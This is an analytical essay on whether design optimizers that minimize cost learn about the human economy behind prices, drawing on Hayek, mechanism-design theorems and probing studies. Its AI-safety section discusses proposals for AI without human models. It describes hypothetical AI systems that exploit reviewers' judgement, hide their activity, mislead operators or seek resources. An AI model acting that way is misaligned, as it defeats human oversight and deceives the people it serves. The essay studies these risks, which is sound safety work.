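# What Design Optimizers Learn About Human Economies from Prices and Cost Functions

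## What a cost-minimizing program might learn about the economy

An optimizer is a program that searches for the design or plan that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. Engineers use optimizers to shape machine parts, route pipes and schedule power stations. Often the objective is to minimize cost, which the program calculates for each candidate using a cost function, either a formula or a trained model. Prices enter this function as plain numbers, such as dollars per kilogram of steel or per minute of machine time. Each price depends on conditions in the wider economy, which for aluminium include the costs of ore and electricity, smelter wages, import duties and demand from carmakers. How much an optimizer learns about these conditions by minimizing cost is an open question, and the answer matters to some proposals for making AI systems safe.

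Take a program that must design a bracket to hold a pump to a wall. It may use steel or aluminium and any shape that carries the load without bending too far. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the best steel shape needs 1.2 kg of metal and ten minutes of machining, and the best aluminium shape 0.6 kg and nine minutes. With steel at $1 a kilogram, aluminium at $3 and machine time at $1 a minute, the steel bracket costs $11.20 and the aluminium one $10.80. Write *s*, *a* and *m* for the three prices. The program picks aluminium whenever

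0.6*a* < 1.2*s* + *m*

and at these prices it changes to steel once aluminium passes about $3.67. A rise to $4 therefore changes the bracket. A new tariff could cause that rise, and so could a strike at a mine that digs bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Lower wages for machinists could have the same effect with aluminium still at $3, if they brought machine time below 60 cents a minute. So mines, tariffs and wages all bear on the choice, yet none of them appears in the inequality. In what sense, if any, does the program know about them?

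The workshop that runs this program is a price-taker, meaning that it buys too little to affect prices and treats them as fixed. Most published design systems also treat prices as fixed. In *Generative Design for Performance Enhancement, Weight Reduction, and its Industrial Implications* (2020), generative-design software compares versions of a real bracket by "fully burdened cost", and the version chosen is aluminium cut on a three-axis mill. *Multimaterial topology optimization for finite strain elastoplasticity* (2025) describes a program that builds metal sheets out of titanium, bronze, steel and nickel-chromium under a limit on total price. The program receives each metal's price as a single number, with no separate information about what caused it. Under the limit, it uses as little nickel-chromium as possible because that metal has the highest price of the four.

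The system in *Generative Manufacturing* (Chen, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) takes in more economic information. Developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Lockheed Martin, it designed a rocket engine mount using suppliers' cost and delivery estimates. Each supplier runs its own scheduling program, which works from the supplier's accepted orders, free machines and stocks of material but sends back only a bid, protecting the supplier's business information. A backlog at one machine shop can therefore change the engine mount even though the design program never receives the order book. But the system also sends out trial parts at the start and works out how mass, stiffness, cost and lead time are related for each supplier, which gives it a rough model of how each supplier's bids behave.

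### The argument over AI without human models

A bracket program's grasp of economics matters for AI safety because some researchers have proposed building domain-restricted systems, which developers would train and use only on a technical domain in the hope that the systems will lack knowledge of people, institutions or themselves. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early and influential case for this. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into designs without human models, meaning anything inside an AI system that represents how people think, value or behave.

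Kumar and Garrabrant argue that audits are less reliable when an AI system models its reviewers. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and human reviewers check the plan before anyone builds it. A plan that looks good to the reviewers is fair evidence of a good plan if the system has no model of them, but a system that does model them can settle on plans that exploit errors in their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score keeps rising but becomes a worse measure of how well the student understands the material. They concede that leaving out the model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject odd-looking plans and rebuild the system are also selecting for plans that get past them. They expect this selection pressure to be much weaker.

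Their other main argument concerns manipulation. A system that tries to hide its activity, break into a secure network or mislead its operators will do better with a good psychological model of the people involved. A faulty system without such a model is less able to do these things.

The essay also lists difficulties, one of which is that even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human ..." Its examples are transit planning and puzzles. A price list may plausibly leak such information too, and it is hard to leave out. Even if a developer strips every sentence about people from an engineering system's training data, the system will still need aluminium prices.

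The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with the essay's main argument. He replied that each bit of information about what people want halves the huge space of behaviors an AI system might have, and that the most useful system takes in the most bits and interprets them correctly. Such a system understands people very well, so withholding that understanding limits how useful a system can be. Shah doubted that developers would accept this limit unless there was strong global coordination or one developer had a long lead over the rest. He later gave more weight to oversight. A system is likely to learn about the people who supervise its reasoning, so a strict ban on human models rules out a kind of supervision that might reduce the danger considerably.

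Both positions later shifted a little. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) included a version of the idea called STEM AI, for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Garrabrant and Shah then debated the matter in February 2021. By then Garrabrant's case relied mainly on inspecting a system's thinking. He thought people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he had little hope that they could distinguish honest modeling of humans from manipulation. Shah granted that feedback on a system's reasoning, rather than its results, brings in more information about people than he had assumed. He still thought the plan unlikely to work. He also warned that a far more capable technical system, if it had goals, might seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the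 people in it.

Shah thought that the task a system performs largely determines how much it models people, and he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Garrabrant also saw technical work as the promising place to look for AI without human models. But commercial engineering decisions depend on costs. If a system learns much about the people behind the prices by minimizing cost, restricting AI to engineering excludes less human modeling than either of them assumed.

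### Three senses in which a price contains knowledge

People often say that prices contain knowledge, which can mean several things that require quite different evidence. The working labels below are for comparing cases and are not standard terms in economics or computer science.

*Reflected knowledge* consists of the facts that helped cause a price, whether or not the price's user can tell what they are. If a strike pushed aluminium to $4, the $4 reflects the strike. The bracket program needs only arithmetic to respond suitably, by using less aluminium. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this feature of prices famous.

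*Recoverable knowledge* is what someone could infer from prices, given enough data and background assumptions. Nobody can tell a strike from a tariff by looking at the figure of $4 alone. An analyst who also had foreign aluminium prices might be able to, because a tariff raises the domestic price above the foreign one, while a strike at a large mine tends to raise both. The analyst would still need considerable background knowledge, including the idea of a tariff, to interpret a gap between the two prices, and a change in shipping costs could produce much the same pattern.

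*Represented knowledge* consists of the facts a system stores or computes and can use to make choices. The bracket program represents three prices, the strengths of two metals and the costs it has calculated. It has no entry for strikes, and nothing else in it represents them.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested a way to make this last sense testable in a comment on Flint (2021), *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. Economists normally treat a budget as a constraint on what an agent can do, and Wentworth treats missing information as a constraint too. An agent that cannot distinguish two possible worlds must act the same way in both. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart, for example, has to work them identically. To test the bracket program, one would run it in two worlds with identical prices, one with a tariff and the other with a strike. It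 would produce the same bracket in both. If the brackets differed, some information about the cause must have reached the program.

The test works in only one direction, because identical brackets do not prove that a program is ignorant of why a price rose. The program could store the cause and never have occasion to use it. Flint gives the example of a crew that draws an accurate map of a coastline before their ship sinks with the map aboard. No action ever depended on the map, but it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge. Settling the question also requires looking inside the program.

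Whether knowing the cause helps a program depends on its objective. A program that minimizes today's cost gains nothing by distinguishing a strike from a tariff, since both affect its score only through the $4. But suppose the workshop must commit to one metal for five years. The strike may end within weeks and the tariff may outlast the contract, so the better metal can depend on the cause even though today's prices are the same in either case. An optimizer scored on five-year cost would benefit from any clue to the cause, and if it learns from experience, training would reward it for detecting such clues.

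### The nearest measurements

No published experiment appears to have looked inside a design optimizer for facts about the economy behind its prices. Any answer has to draw on economic research into what information prices transmit and operations research into how optimizers compute with them. The reason for asking comes from AI safety. The closest direct evidence comes from neural networks that predict markets.

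Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, trained networks on the stream of orders in simulated markets. One simulation mixed four types of trader, including momentum traders, who follow recent price movements, and market makers, who keep standing offers on both sides. The networks received the public orders, with no trader identities and no indication that there were different types of trader. Acero then fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the share of momentum traders with an R² of 0.92 and the share of market makers with 0.97, where 1 is perfect recovery. Probes on an untrained network scored 0.42 and 0.81, so training accounts for only part of the result, though a large part for momentum traders. The trained networks had learned to represent something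 about who was in the market from the orders alone.

In another of Acero's simulated markets, a network trained on a single set of market conditions failed on new ones. With the total amount of data held fixed, performance improved as the number of sets increased, leveling off only at around 256. An optimizer that works from one fixed price list is much closer to the single-set end of that range.

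Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, found something similar on a smaller scale. Their networks received 21 past returns on each of six simulated assets and forecast the size of the next movement. Probes could recover the hidden volatility that drove the returns, with a median R² between about 0.80 and 0.91 depending on the network and the training method. In some versions, the network's own output used this information noticeably less well than the probe did, so the network, like Flint's ship, held more information than it acted on.

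Good prediction does not guarantee this kind of learning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it predicted were badly wrong, and the law they implied made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data. Newton's law can be recovered from orbits, as Newton did using Kepler's account of them, but the network had relied on piecemeal rules. Vafa and colleagues also note that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same internal activity, and an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network uses. Acero partly addresses this problem by showing that the market networks predict almost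 as well as the theoretical optimum, which they could hardly do without using the hidden state, but leaves direct interventions on that state to future work.

All these networks also differ from the bracket program in that they were trained to predict what comes next, and information about the market's hidden state helped them do so. The bracket program is given the price and has nothing to predict. The market results therefore apply mostly to optimizers that forecast prices or contain a trained model of cost, and hardly at all to one that reads prices from a table.

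Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill of the Bank of England showed in *Revealing economic facts* (2025) that a linear model can estimate county unemployment or company assets from the internal activity of large language models, often more accurately than the models' written answers do. The advantage was largest for obscure statistics, such as the share of a county's mortgages at least 90 days behind on payment. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) warns against reading economic understanding into a probe that predicts inflation from a language model's activity. But these models learned from text, which a domain-restricted system is supposed to go without. A bracket optimizer built on top of one would contain a good deal of economic information before it received any prices.

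## Hayek's tin example and acting on a price without knowing its cause

People can respond sensibly to a price without knowing what moved it. Hayek (1945) built an account of markets on this fact in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The same fact is the simplest reason to expect a cost-minimizing program not to learn about the economy. Hayek was arguing against central planners and writing about people, so his argument needs some changes before it applies to an optimizer.

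Hayek begins by observing that nobody holds all the facts an economy depends on. Experts may be able to collect scientific knowledge in one place, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle part of the week or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. His examples of people who make a living from such knowledge include the shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers and the arbitrageur who profits from differences in a commodity's price between places. Statistics contain little of this knowledge because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality.

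Hayek concludes that decisions should fall to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts. This person must still fit his plans to events elsewhere, but Hayek argues that he needs to know about hardly any of them. A manufacturer can respond to a shortage of screws of one size without knowing its cause. He only needs to know how much harder the screws are to get than the other things he uses, and he can read that from their relative prices.

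### From a tin mine to a bracket

Hayek's example is tin. Either a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, and he thinks it "very significant" that tin users need not care which. The people who know of the event directly move resources in response, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to the substitutes of those substitutes, and to the things people make from tin. Hayek doesn't name any substitutes. An invented version can end at the pump bracket from the previous section, with steel at $1 a kilogram and machine time at $1 a minute:

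1. A tin mine closes. Traders who hear of it bid more for the remaining tin, and the price rises.
2. A cannery packs its food in tinplate, which is steel sheet with a thin coat of tin. Its buyer sees tinplate go up and orders aluminium cans instead, without having heard about the mine.
3. Orders from canneries push aluminium from $3 to $3.80 a kilogram. The bracket program now calculates $11.28 for the aluminium bracket and $11.20 for the steel one, and changes to steel.

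The program has adjusted to a tin shortage although tin is not on its price list. If the shortage had come from a new use for tin, the second and third steps would have been the same. Hayek compares producers in this position to an engineer watching a few dials. The economist Steven Horwitz calls prices "knowledge surrogates". The term fits the bracket program well because the $3.80 stands in for knowledge that the program doesn't have.

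According to *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, a price is both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond to it. The program doesn't need the message, because the price is part of the number it minimizes. It would still switch to steel if the $3.80 were a penalty in a game.

### The argument applied to optimizers

Hayek's claim is about what people need to know. A claim about what programs learn requires a further premise, the third one here:

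1. A price-taker needs only the price, and not its cause, to choose the cheapest plan.
2. A price does not identify its cause, because different causes can produce the same figure.
3. A program does not learn facts that its inputs leave out and its objective does not reward.
4. Therefore, optimizing against a price teaches a program nothing about the cause.

### When the price is enough

Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) restates Hayek's point by calling it redundant for a tin user to know whether supply or demand moved. For the bracket program, this is easy to prove. Write *d* for a design, *p* for the list of prices and *z* for whatever caused them. The cost *C* depends only on the design and the prices, so once the program has the prices, its expected cost is

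E[*C*(*d*, *p*) | *p*, *z*] = *C*(*d*, *p*)

and the cause drops out. The best design is the same whatever anyone believes about mines.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the same reasoning to set aside trivial cases. Their main theorem is that an agent that keeps deciding well through a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The theorem excludes tasks in which one policy is best in every environment, as happens when the agent observes everything its payoff depends on. An agent in that position, such as a price-taker with an up-to-date price list, can do the task perfectly without learning anything about its surroundings.

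The proof assumes that the workshop will pay the listed prices, which fails if the workshop has to commit to one metal for five years. Suppose aluminium is at $4 and the workshop makes the same number of brackets each year. If a strike raised the price to $4 and it returns to $3 after a year, aluminium will average $3.20, and the aluminium bracket will be 28 cents cheaper than the steel one. If a tariff raised the price and lasts all five years, the steel bracket will be 20 cents cheaper. A program that assigns the two causes equal probability will choose aluminium and overpay by 20 cents a bracket whenever the cause is a tariff. Knowing the cause would save an average of 10 cents a bracket.

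Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), who defend economic planning, use Hayek's tin example in *Against Hayek* to argue that a tin user has to know why the price rose. Tin may be expensive because miners are on strike or because the accessible reserves are running out, and a sensible response to one would be a mistake in the other. Klein (2013), in *Entrepreneurship and Knowledge*, is much more sympathetic to Hayek but also notes that prices embody information about the past, while entrepreneurs have to judge the future. He quotes a passage from Carsten Jensen's novel *We, the Drowned* in which a ship broker has to follow the Russo-Japanese War, union demands and distant earthquakes because any of them may affect his profits. The broker has never tasted soy cake, but he knows what people use it for and where they want it.

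Hayek's account is compatible with a broker needing to know why the price of tin changed. Hayek says only that "the great majority" of tin users can act without knowing the cause, and his shipper and arbitrageur earn their income by knowing things that others don't. An optimizer that traded tin would be doing the same job as they do and would have the same reasons to learn the cause.

The best reply to the forecasting objection is that a workshop can often pay someone else to forecast. If a supplier offers aluminium at a fixed price for five years, the supplier has to worry about strikes and tariffs, and the program again only has to compare two numbers. Without such a contract, the program can assume that today's prices will last. Cockshott and Cottrell, following Keynes, describe firms that do this and are regularly wrong. A program that does the same can ignore the causes of prices, but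 its errors will cost its owner some money. The objection therefore still succeeds when no long contract is on offer and the optimizer is scored on what it eventually pays.

How much would that optimizer have to learn? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with several successive steps must have learned how its environment changes. An outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. If the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error in the estimate of any transition probability *P* is no more than

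√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a perfect agent and an even chance, goals of 51 steps reduce the error to at most 0.1. But an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action has no need to learn the probabilities, and its choices reveal nothing about them, even if they are always optimal. A program that minimizes today's cost is close to this kind of agent.

The theorem about longer goals doesn't show that a forecaster must learn about strikes. It covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, such as the strike behind a price. A program might learn that sudden jumps in the aluminium price usually fade without having any concept of a miner. Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closer, because it includes hidden causes and applies to agents whose decisions don't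 affect their environment, such as price-takers. But it requires good decisions under a far wider range of changes than any purchasing program is likely to face. Together, the two results suggest that pressure to learn causes increases with the length of the commitment and the variety of conditions, but they don't show that an ordinary five-year contract is enough to make a program learn them.

### What a price leaves out

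Cockshott and Cottrell's second criticism is that prices lose information. Describing how an economy of *n* products fits together requires a table with *n*² entries, showing how much of each product goes into making every other, but there are only *n* prices. With a thousand products, the table has a million entries, compared with a thousand prices. They add that this somewhat overstates the information in the table, since most entries are zero in practice, but the reduction is still very large.

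Figures from a small model economy in their paper show what the loss means. Making a ton of iron takes 0.05 tons of iron, 2 tons of coal and 20 days of labor. A ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of coal, 0.1 tons of iron and 3 days. Suppose that labor costs $1 a day and that each good sells for exactly what it costs to make. The two prices must then satisfy

iron = 0.05 × iron + 2 × coal + 20
coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.1 × iron + 3

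which gives $39.29 for iron and $8.66 for coal. Now let the ironworks change their method, using one ton of coal less and 8.66 more days of labor for each ton of iron. Iron still costs $39.29, so no other price moves either. The coal mines have lost much of their business and the ironworks have hired many more people, yet the price list is identical. Nobody could detect the change from the list, however clever their analysis.

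Cockshott and Cottrell ask how prices could regulate an economy at all given this loss of information. For an optimizer, the same loss supports Hayek's picture of the ignorant user, since a program cannot recover the missing information from the price. Their two criticisms therefore have opposite effects on the argument. A buyer making a long commitment needs to know the cause of a price but cannot learn it from that price alone, so the buyer has to look for other data.

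Some knowledge never reaches the price. The Knowledge Problem newsletter essay *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* points out that prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell. For example, a can of sparkling water may be worth little to a traveler standing next to a free fountain and a lot to someone who has just walked five miles in the sun. If both buy one, the seller's records show two sales but not why each person bought.

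A long history of prices contains much more information than a single price. Cockshott and Cottrell calculate that if the price of a cup of coffee changes once a year, it carries about 0.004 bits of information on an ordinary day and about 12 bits on the day it changes. A program given one fixed price list has no changes to learn from, but an analyst with years of data can compare jumps that faded with jumps that lasted. Researchers have also worked out parts of a power grid's layout from electricity prices.

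In Hayek's example, a closed mine reduces the amount of tin sold while a new use normally increases it, so sales figures could distinguish these two causes of a price rise when the price alone cannot. Cockshott and Cottrell think Hayek neglects information about quantities. They describe an engineer choosing components for a digital television box, who should check suppliers' stocks and whether there is a second source, as well as the price. Hayek does concede that when quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens through other contract terms. Design programs that receive delivery times, as the one for the rocket engine mount did, have some of this non-price information.

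A defender of the argument can reply that even if richer data make it possible to infer a cause, a program that minimizes today's cost doesn't need to infer it. This assumes that programs don't learn what their objective doesn't reward. That is plainly true of the bracket program, which does arithmetic and keeps nothing between runs, but it is only a tendency in trained networks, which can hold information they never use. Even a trained network could not tell a strike from a tariff at the same price without further input, such as dates, supplier names or order volumes.

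### Local knowledge and discovery

Hayek's tin users know little about distant mines but a great deal about their own trade. *Hayek on Prices and Knowledge* (2010) draws on his psychological theory, in which people interpret every sensation in the light of past experience, and argues that they interpret every price in the light of local knowledge. The cannery's buyer may know which foods corrode aluminium and which supplier tends to raise prices before a holiday, so she might guess the cause of a price rise without being told. The bracket program has only the knowledge that engineers wrote into it, such as the strengths of metals and machining times. So the comparison with Hayek's buyers is imperfect, but the difference is that the program has less knowledge to work with, which also makes it easier to mislead. If nobody entered the fact that a metal corrodes, the program will choose that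 metal when its price is low. A system trained on trade journals and old correspondence would be much more like the buyer.

A later lecture by Hayek, given in 1968 and translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), suggests a different objection. He complains that economists start with a given stock of scarce goods, when people have to discover through competition which goods are scarce and even which things count as goods. During this search, prices show people where it is worth looking. An optimizer that reads prices from a table treats provisional results of the search as finished data, so Hayek might have objected to using his tin example to describe it.

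For a program with a fixed table of prices, the objection only strengthens the case that the program is ignorant, since the table is a snapshot of a process in which the program takes no part. A program that asks suppliers for bids, like the one for the engine mount, participates in that process. Its requests produce prices that would not otherwise exist, and it can use high bids to decide where to search for a cheaper shape or material, even if the bids come with no explanation.

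An optimizer in the position of Hayek's tin user has the current price and can calculate how its best plan changes with that price. No one could work out from the price alone what made tin scarce, though a long price history or sales figures could narrow the possibilities. The optimizer lacks information about the cause of the scarcity and how long it will last, and it lacks the experience that might let a human buyer guess.

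## Theorems on how much information prices must carry

Hayek claimed that people in a market need to know very little, but he didn't say how to measure how little. The economist Leonid Hurwicz provided a way in 1960, and others have since proved how many numbers any system must communicate to distribute goods without waste. Other theorems address the reverse problem of how much someone who sees only prices can work out about the economy behind them. This problem matters more for an optimizer.

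### Counting the numbers in a message

Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). People send messages, and a fixed rule turns each collection of messages into an outcome, such as who gets which goods. A market is a mechanism in this sense, and so is a planning office to which everyone reports.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter turned the comparison into a theorem in 1974. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) gives a simple way to picture their set-up. Each trader knows only his or her own preferences. An oracle who knows everyone's preferences makes a public announcement, which each trader accepts or rejects based on his or her own preferences. Acceptance by every trader must prove to an outsider who knows no one's preferences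 that the proposed allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. In a market, the announcement is a list of prices and trades, and a trader accepts if the proposed trade is the best one affordable at those prices.

The message space is the set of all announcements that the oracle might need, and its dimension is how many real numbers it takes to specify one of them. Take *N* traders and *L* goods. Only relative prices matter, so there are *L* − 1 prices to announce. What a trader buys must equal in value what the trader sells, so *L* − 1 trades determine the remaining one. Everything sold must also have a buyer, so the trades of *N* − 1 people determine those of the last person. The total is

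(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1)

With 100 traders and 50 goods, the announcement contains 49 prices and 4,851 trades, a total of 4,900 numbers. Each trader needs only the 49 prices to decide what to buy and sell.

Mount and Reiter showed that no mechanism with a smaller message space can reach Pareto optimal allocations across the whole range of ordinary preferences. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, gives a version for individuals, in which each consumer must report at least *L* − 1 numbers and receive at least *L* − 1. So a developer could not give a purchasing program less information than a price list contains and expect it to help the economy reach an efficient allocation whatever people wanted.

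Counting the numbers in a message would mean nothing without a further condition, because a single real number can hold many others. Someone could send 0.27 and 0.85 as the one number 0.2875 by alternating their digits. But a tiny error can badly distort what the receiver decodes. The number 0.2000 decodes to 0.20 and 0.00, while 0.1999 decodes to 0.19 and 0.99, so an error of 0.0001 moves the second number across almost its whole range. Mount and Reiter excluded such codes by requiring, roughly, that a small change in preferences never forces a large jump in the message. Nisan and Segal treat two messages as close only if people would accept them in similar circumstances. Walker (1977), in *On the informational size of message spaces*, shows that Mount and Reiter's result is true under some definitions of informational efficiency, including an intuitively appealing one, and false under others.

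Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, notes that people could not communicate ordinary preferences in full in any finite time, so compared with full communication, a market's saving is infinite. But the saving shrinks quickly if preferences are simple. In an economy with 100 people and 50 goods, if everyone spends a fixed share of income on each good, 49 shares describe a person's preferences completely. A planner who already knew what everyone owned could then collect the whole economy's preferences in 4,900 numbers, exactly as many as the market uses. The market's advantage is that it works with complicated preferences without anyone having to describe them.

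### Jordan's theorem and a common overstatement

Mount and Reiter's result leaves open whether some other mechanism could do equally well with the same number of dimensions. Jordan (1982), in *The competitive allocation process is informationally efficient uniquely*, proved that none can. For economies in which people only exchange goods, the competitive market is the sole decentralized mechanism that

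1. always reaches Pareto optimal allocations,
2. leaves each consumer at least as well off as before trading,
3. satisfies certain regularity conditions, and
4. has the smallest message space compatible with the other three.

Kirman and Calsamiglia (1993), in *A Unique Informationally Efficient and Decentralized Mechanism with Fair Outcomes*, show that reaching fair allocations takes at least *N* × *L* dimensions, or 5,000 in the example. The mechanism they single out still uses prices but gives everyone the same income.

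The theorems also hold only for certain kinds of economy. Maskin's version assumes that people care only about their own consumption, which excludes pollution and public goods. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the minimality result to production, but only where technology is convex, which rules out economies of scale. Engineers constantly deal with economies of scale, as when a mold costs the same whether it makes ten parts or ten thousand. *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized Pareto-Satisfactory Mechanisms* (Tian 2004) shows that a finite message can still be enough without convexity if firms price at marginal cost and the mechanism also transfers income between people.

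Writers sometimes overstate these results. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) says the familiar picture of a price as a telegram, with scarcity, demand and expectation compressed into one number, is literally "a dimension-counting theorem". The theorem does count dimensions, but 99% of the numbers in the example are quantities traded and only 1% are prices. The theorem also doesn't imply that a reader could recover scarcity, demand and expectation from a price, and the basic model doesn't represent expectations separately.

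The count also covers only the communication needed to check an answer that the oracle already has. Finding the answer normally takes repeated rounds of adjustment, which can need far more communication. The model also assumes that everyone answers honestly. *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* (Reiter and Reichelstein, 1988) shows that a mechanism generally needs a larger message space when people choose their messages strategically. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can guarantee Pareto optimal outcomes while also making honesty everyone's best policy and leaving nobody worse off for taking part. Maskin concludes that the literature bears out Hayek's claim about how little people need to know, provided there are no significant externalities. That conclusion is sound as a claim about how many figures a trader needs, but it doesn't address how much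 anyone could learn from them.

### Prices in systems that do not quote them

Nisan and Segal prove that if people can value outcomes in money and a system always finds the allocation with the highest total value, the participants' messages must reveal supporting prices. This holds whatever code the messages use, so a planner in such a setting cannot avoid prices by using another kind of signal. At supporting prices, everyone is content with what the allocation gives them, and a seller could not raise more revenue from a different allocation. The prices may differ from person to person, and the price of a bundle need not equal the sum of the prices of its parts.

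A case with one machine and two workshops shows why (the figures are invented). Suppose a message proves, if both workshops accept it, that workshop A should have the machine. A accepts whenever the machine is worth at least $70 to A, and B accepts whenever it is worth at most $60 to B. Each checks only its own value, so any value A accepts can occur with any value B accepts. If B also accepted at $80, both would accept when the machine was worth $70 to A and $80 to B, and the machine would go to the wrong workshop. B's highest acceptable value therefore cannot exceed A's lowest. Any number between them, such as $65, is a price at which A would buy and B would not. Anyone who knows which values each workshop accepts can work out such a price from the message, even though the message doesn't state it.

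The general proof follows the same steps. For each person and each alternative allocation, the price is the largest gain from switching that the message leaves possible for that person. Nobody then wants to switch, since no actual gain can exceed the price. Because people check the message separately, these largest gains could all occur at once. The proposed allocation must be efficient even in that situation, so the gains cannot sum to more than zero, and a seller could not earn more by switching either.

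Hugo Sonnenschein had proved a related result for exchange economies in 1974. In *Universality and Efficiency of Price Mechanism*, Shiraishi, Urai and Murakami (2016) restate it as the existence of a unique dictionary that translates the messages of any mechanism satisfying three axioms into prices. Both theorems bear on attempts to hide the economy from an AI system. If a developer replaced dollar prices with unfamiliar priority codes that still led everyone to an efficient allocation, a system that saw all the codes would still have the information in the prices.

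Indivisible goods may require an enormous number of prices. A pump and its matching motor can be worth more together than separately, so a buyer may need a separate price for every possible bundle. With *L* items there are 2^*L* − 1 bundles, or 1,048,575 for 20 items. Nisan and Segal show that an efficient system cannot in general use fewer numbers. For any buyer, they construct a second buyer such that every division of the items between the two has the same total value. Any error in a bundle's price would then lead one of them to prefer a different bundle, so the prices must match the first buyer's valuations exactly and therefore completely describe what that buyer wants.

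With two buyers, auctioning all the items as a single lot always achieves at least half of the maximum value, but guaranteeing any larger share with 20 items can take at least 184,756 bits. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, 20 ordinary prices are enough for exact efficiency. If buyers only value each extra item less the more they already have, exact efficiency takes at least 184,755 numbers. These lower bounds are mostly for worst cases. Nisan and Segal also prove that the average burden can be exponential, but for probability distributions that they do not claim are realistic. Still, how well prices economize on knowledge, as Hayek described, evidently depends on what is for sale. A few dozen prices can coordinate a trade in metals by the kilogram but may fail for machines that are useful only in combination.

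### Working back from prices to people

An optimizer with a list of 49 prices cannot recover the 4,900 numbers that describe even the simplest economy of 100 people. For example, suppose two people each own one fish and one loaf, and each spends a fixed share of income on fish and the rest on bread. If both spend half on fish, a fish costs one loaf and nobody trades. If one spends everything on fish and the other everything on bread, a fish still costs one loaf, but the first person trades their loaf for the second person's fish. The price is the same for any pair of shares that average one half, so an optimizer can infer the average from the price, but not either person's share.

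Prices can also carry no information about who owns what. *Minimal entropy and uniqueness of price equilibria in a pure exchange economy* (2021) cites a theorem about economies with fixed total resources. If each way of dividing the resources has only one set of equilibrium prices, then those prices are the same for every division. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) considers an analyst who observes total demand at every possible price. Even this analyst cannot, in general, identify the distribution of preferences, and two people could swap both their preferences and their incomes without changing total demand.

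The best-known negative result is the work of Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu in the 1970s on excess demand, the amount by which people want to buy more of each good than there is. If a person has stable preferences, this restricts how their demand responds to prices. Sonnenschein asked whether any of these restrictions carry over to the total for a whole market, and almost none do. If a function varies continuously with prices, depends only on relative prices and always has a total value of zero, then some economy with enough people, all perfectly rational, has that function as its excess demand, except possibly at prices close to zero. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, describes a later theorem by Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showing that any such function is possible even if everyone has identical preferences and owns goods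 in the same proportions.

*Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (Brown and Matzkin, 1996) showed that market data can reveal something about the individuals in a market, although many economists had taken the earlier result to mean that they reveal nothing. Some combinations of prices, individual incomes and total supplies of each good are impossible in any economy of rational consumers, and an observer who knows all three can check for them.

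In an invented example, an island has ten apples and two bananas in the first week. Apples cost $2, bananas cost $1, and Ann spends $12. There are only two bananas, so she must buy between five and six apples. In the second week the supplies and prices are swapped, and she spends $12 on between five and six bananas and at most two apples. Her second basket would have cost at most $9 in the first week, so she must have preferred the first basket. But the first basket would have cost at most $9 in the second week, so she must also have preferred the second. No stable preferences can explain this, and an observer can work that out from the supplies, the prices and Ann's spending without seeing what she bought, but not from the prices alone.

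Carvajal (2005), in *Testable restrictions of general equilibrium in production economies*, shows that such tests remain possible when the economy produces goods, even if nobody observes how much. But Brown warns that the running time of the general procedure for deriving the tests can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

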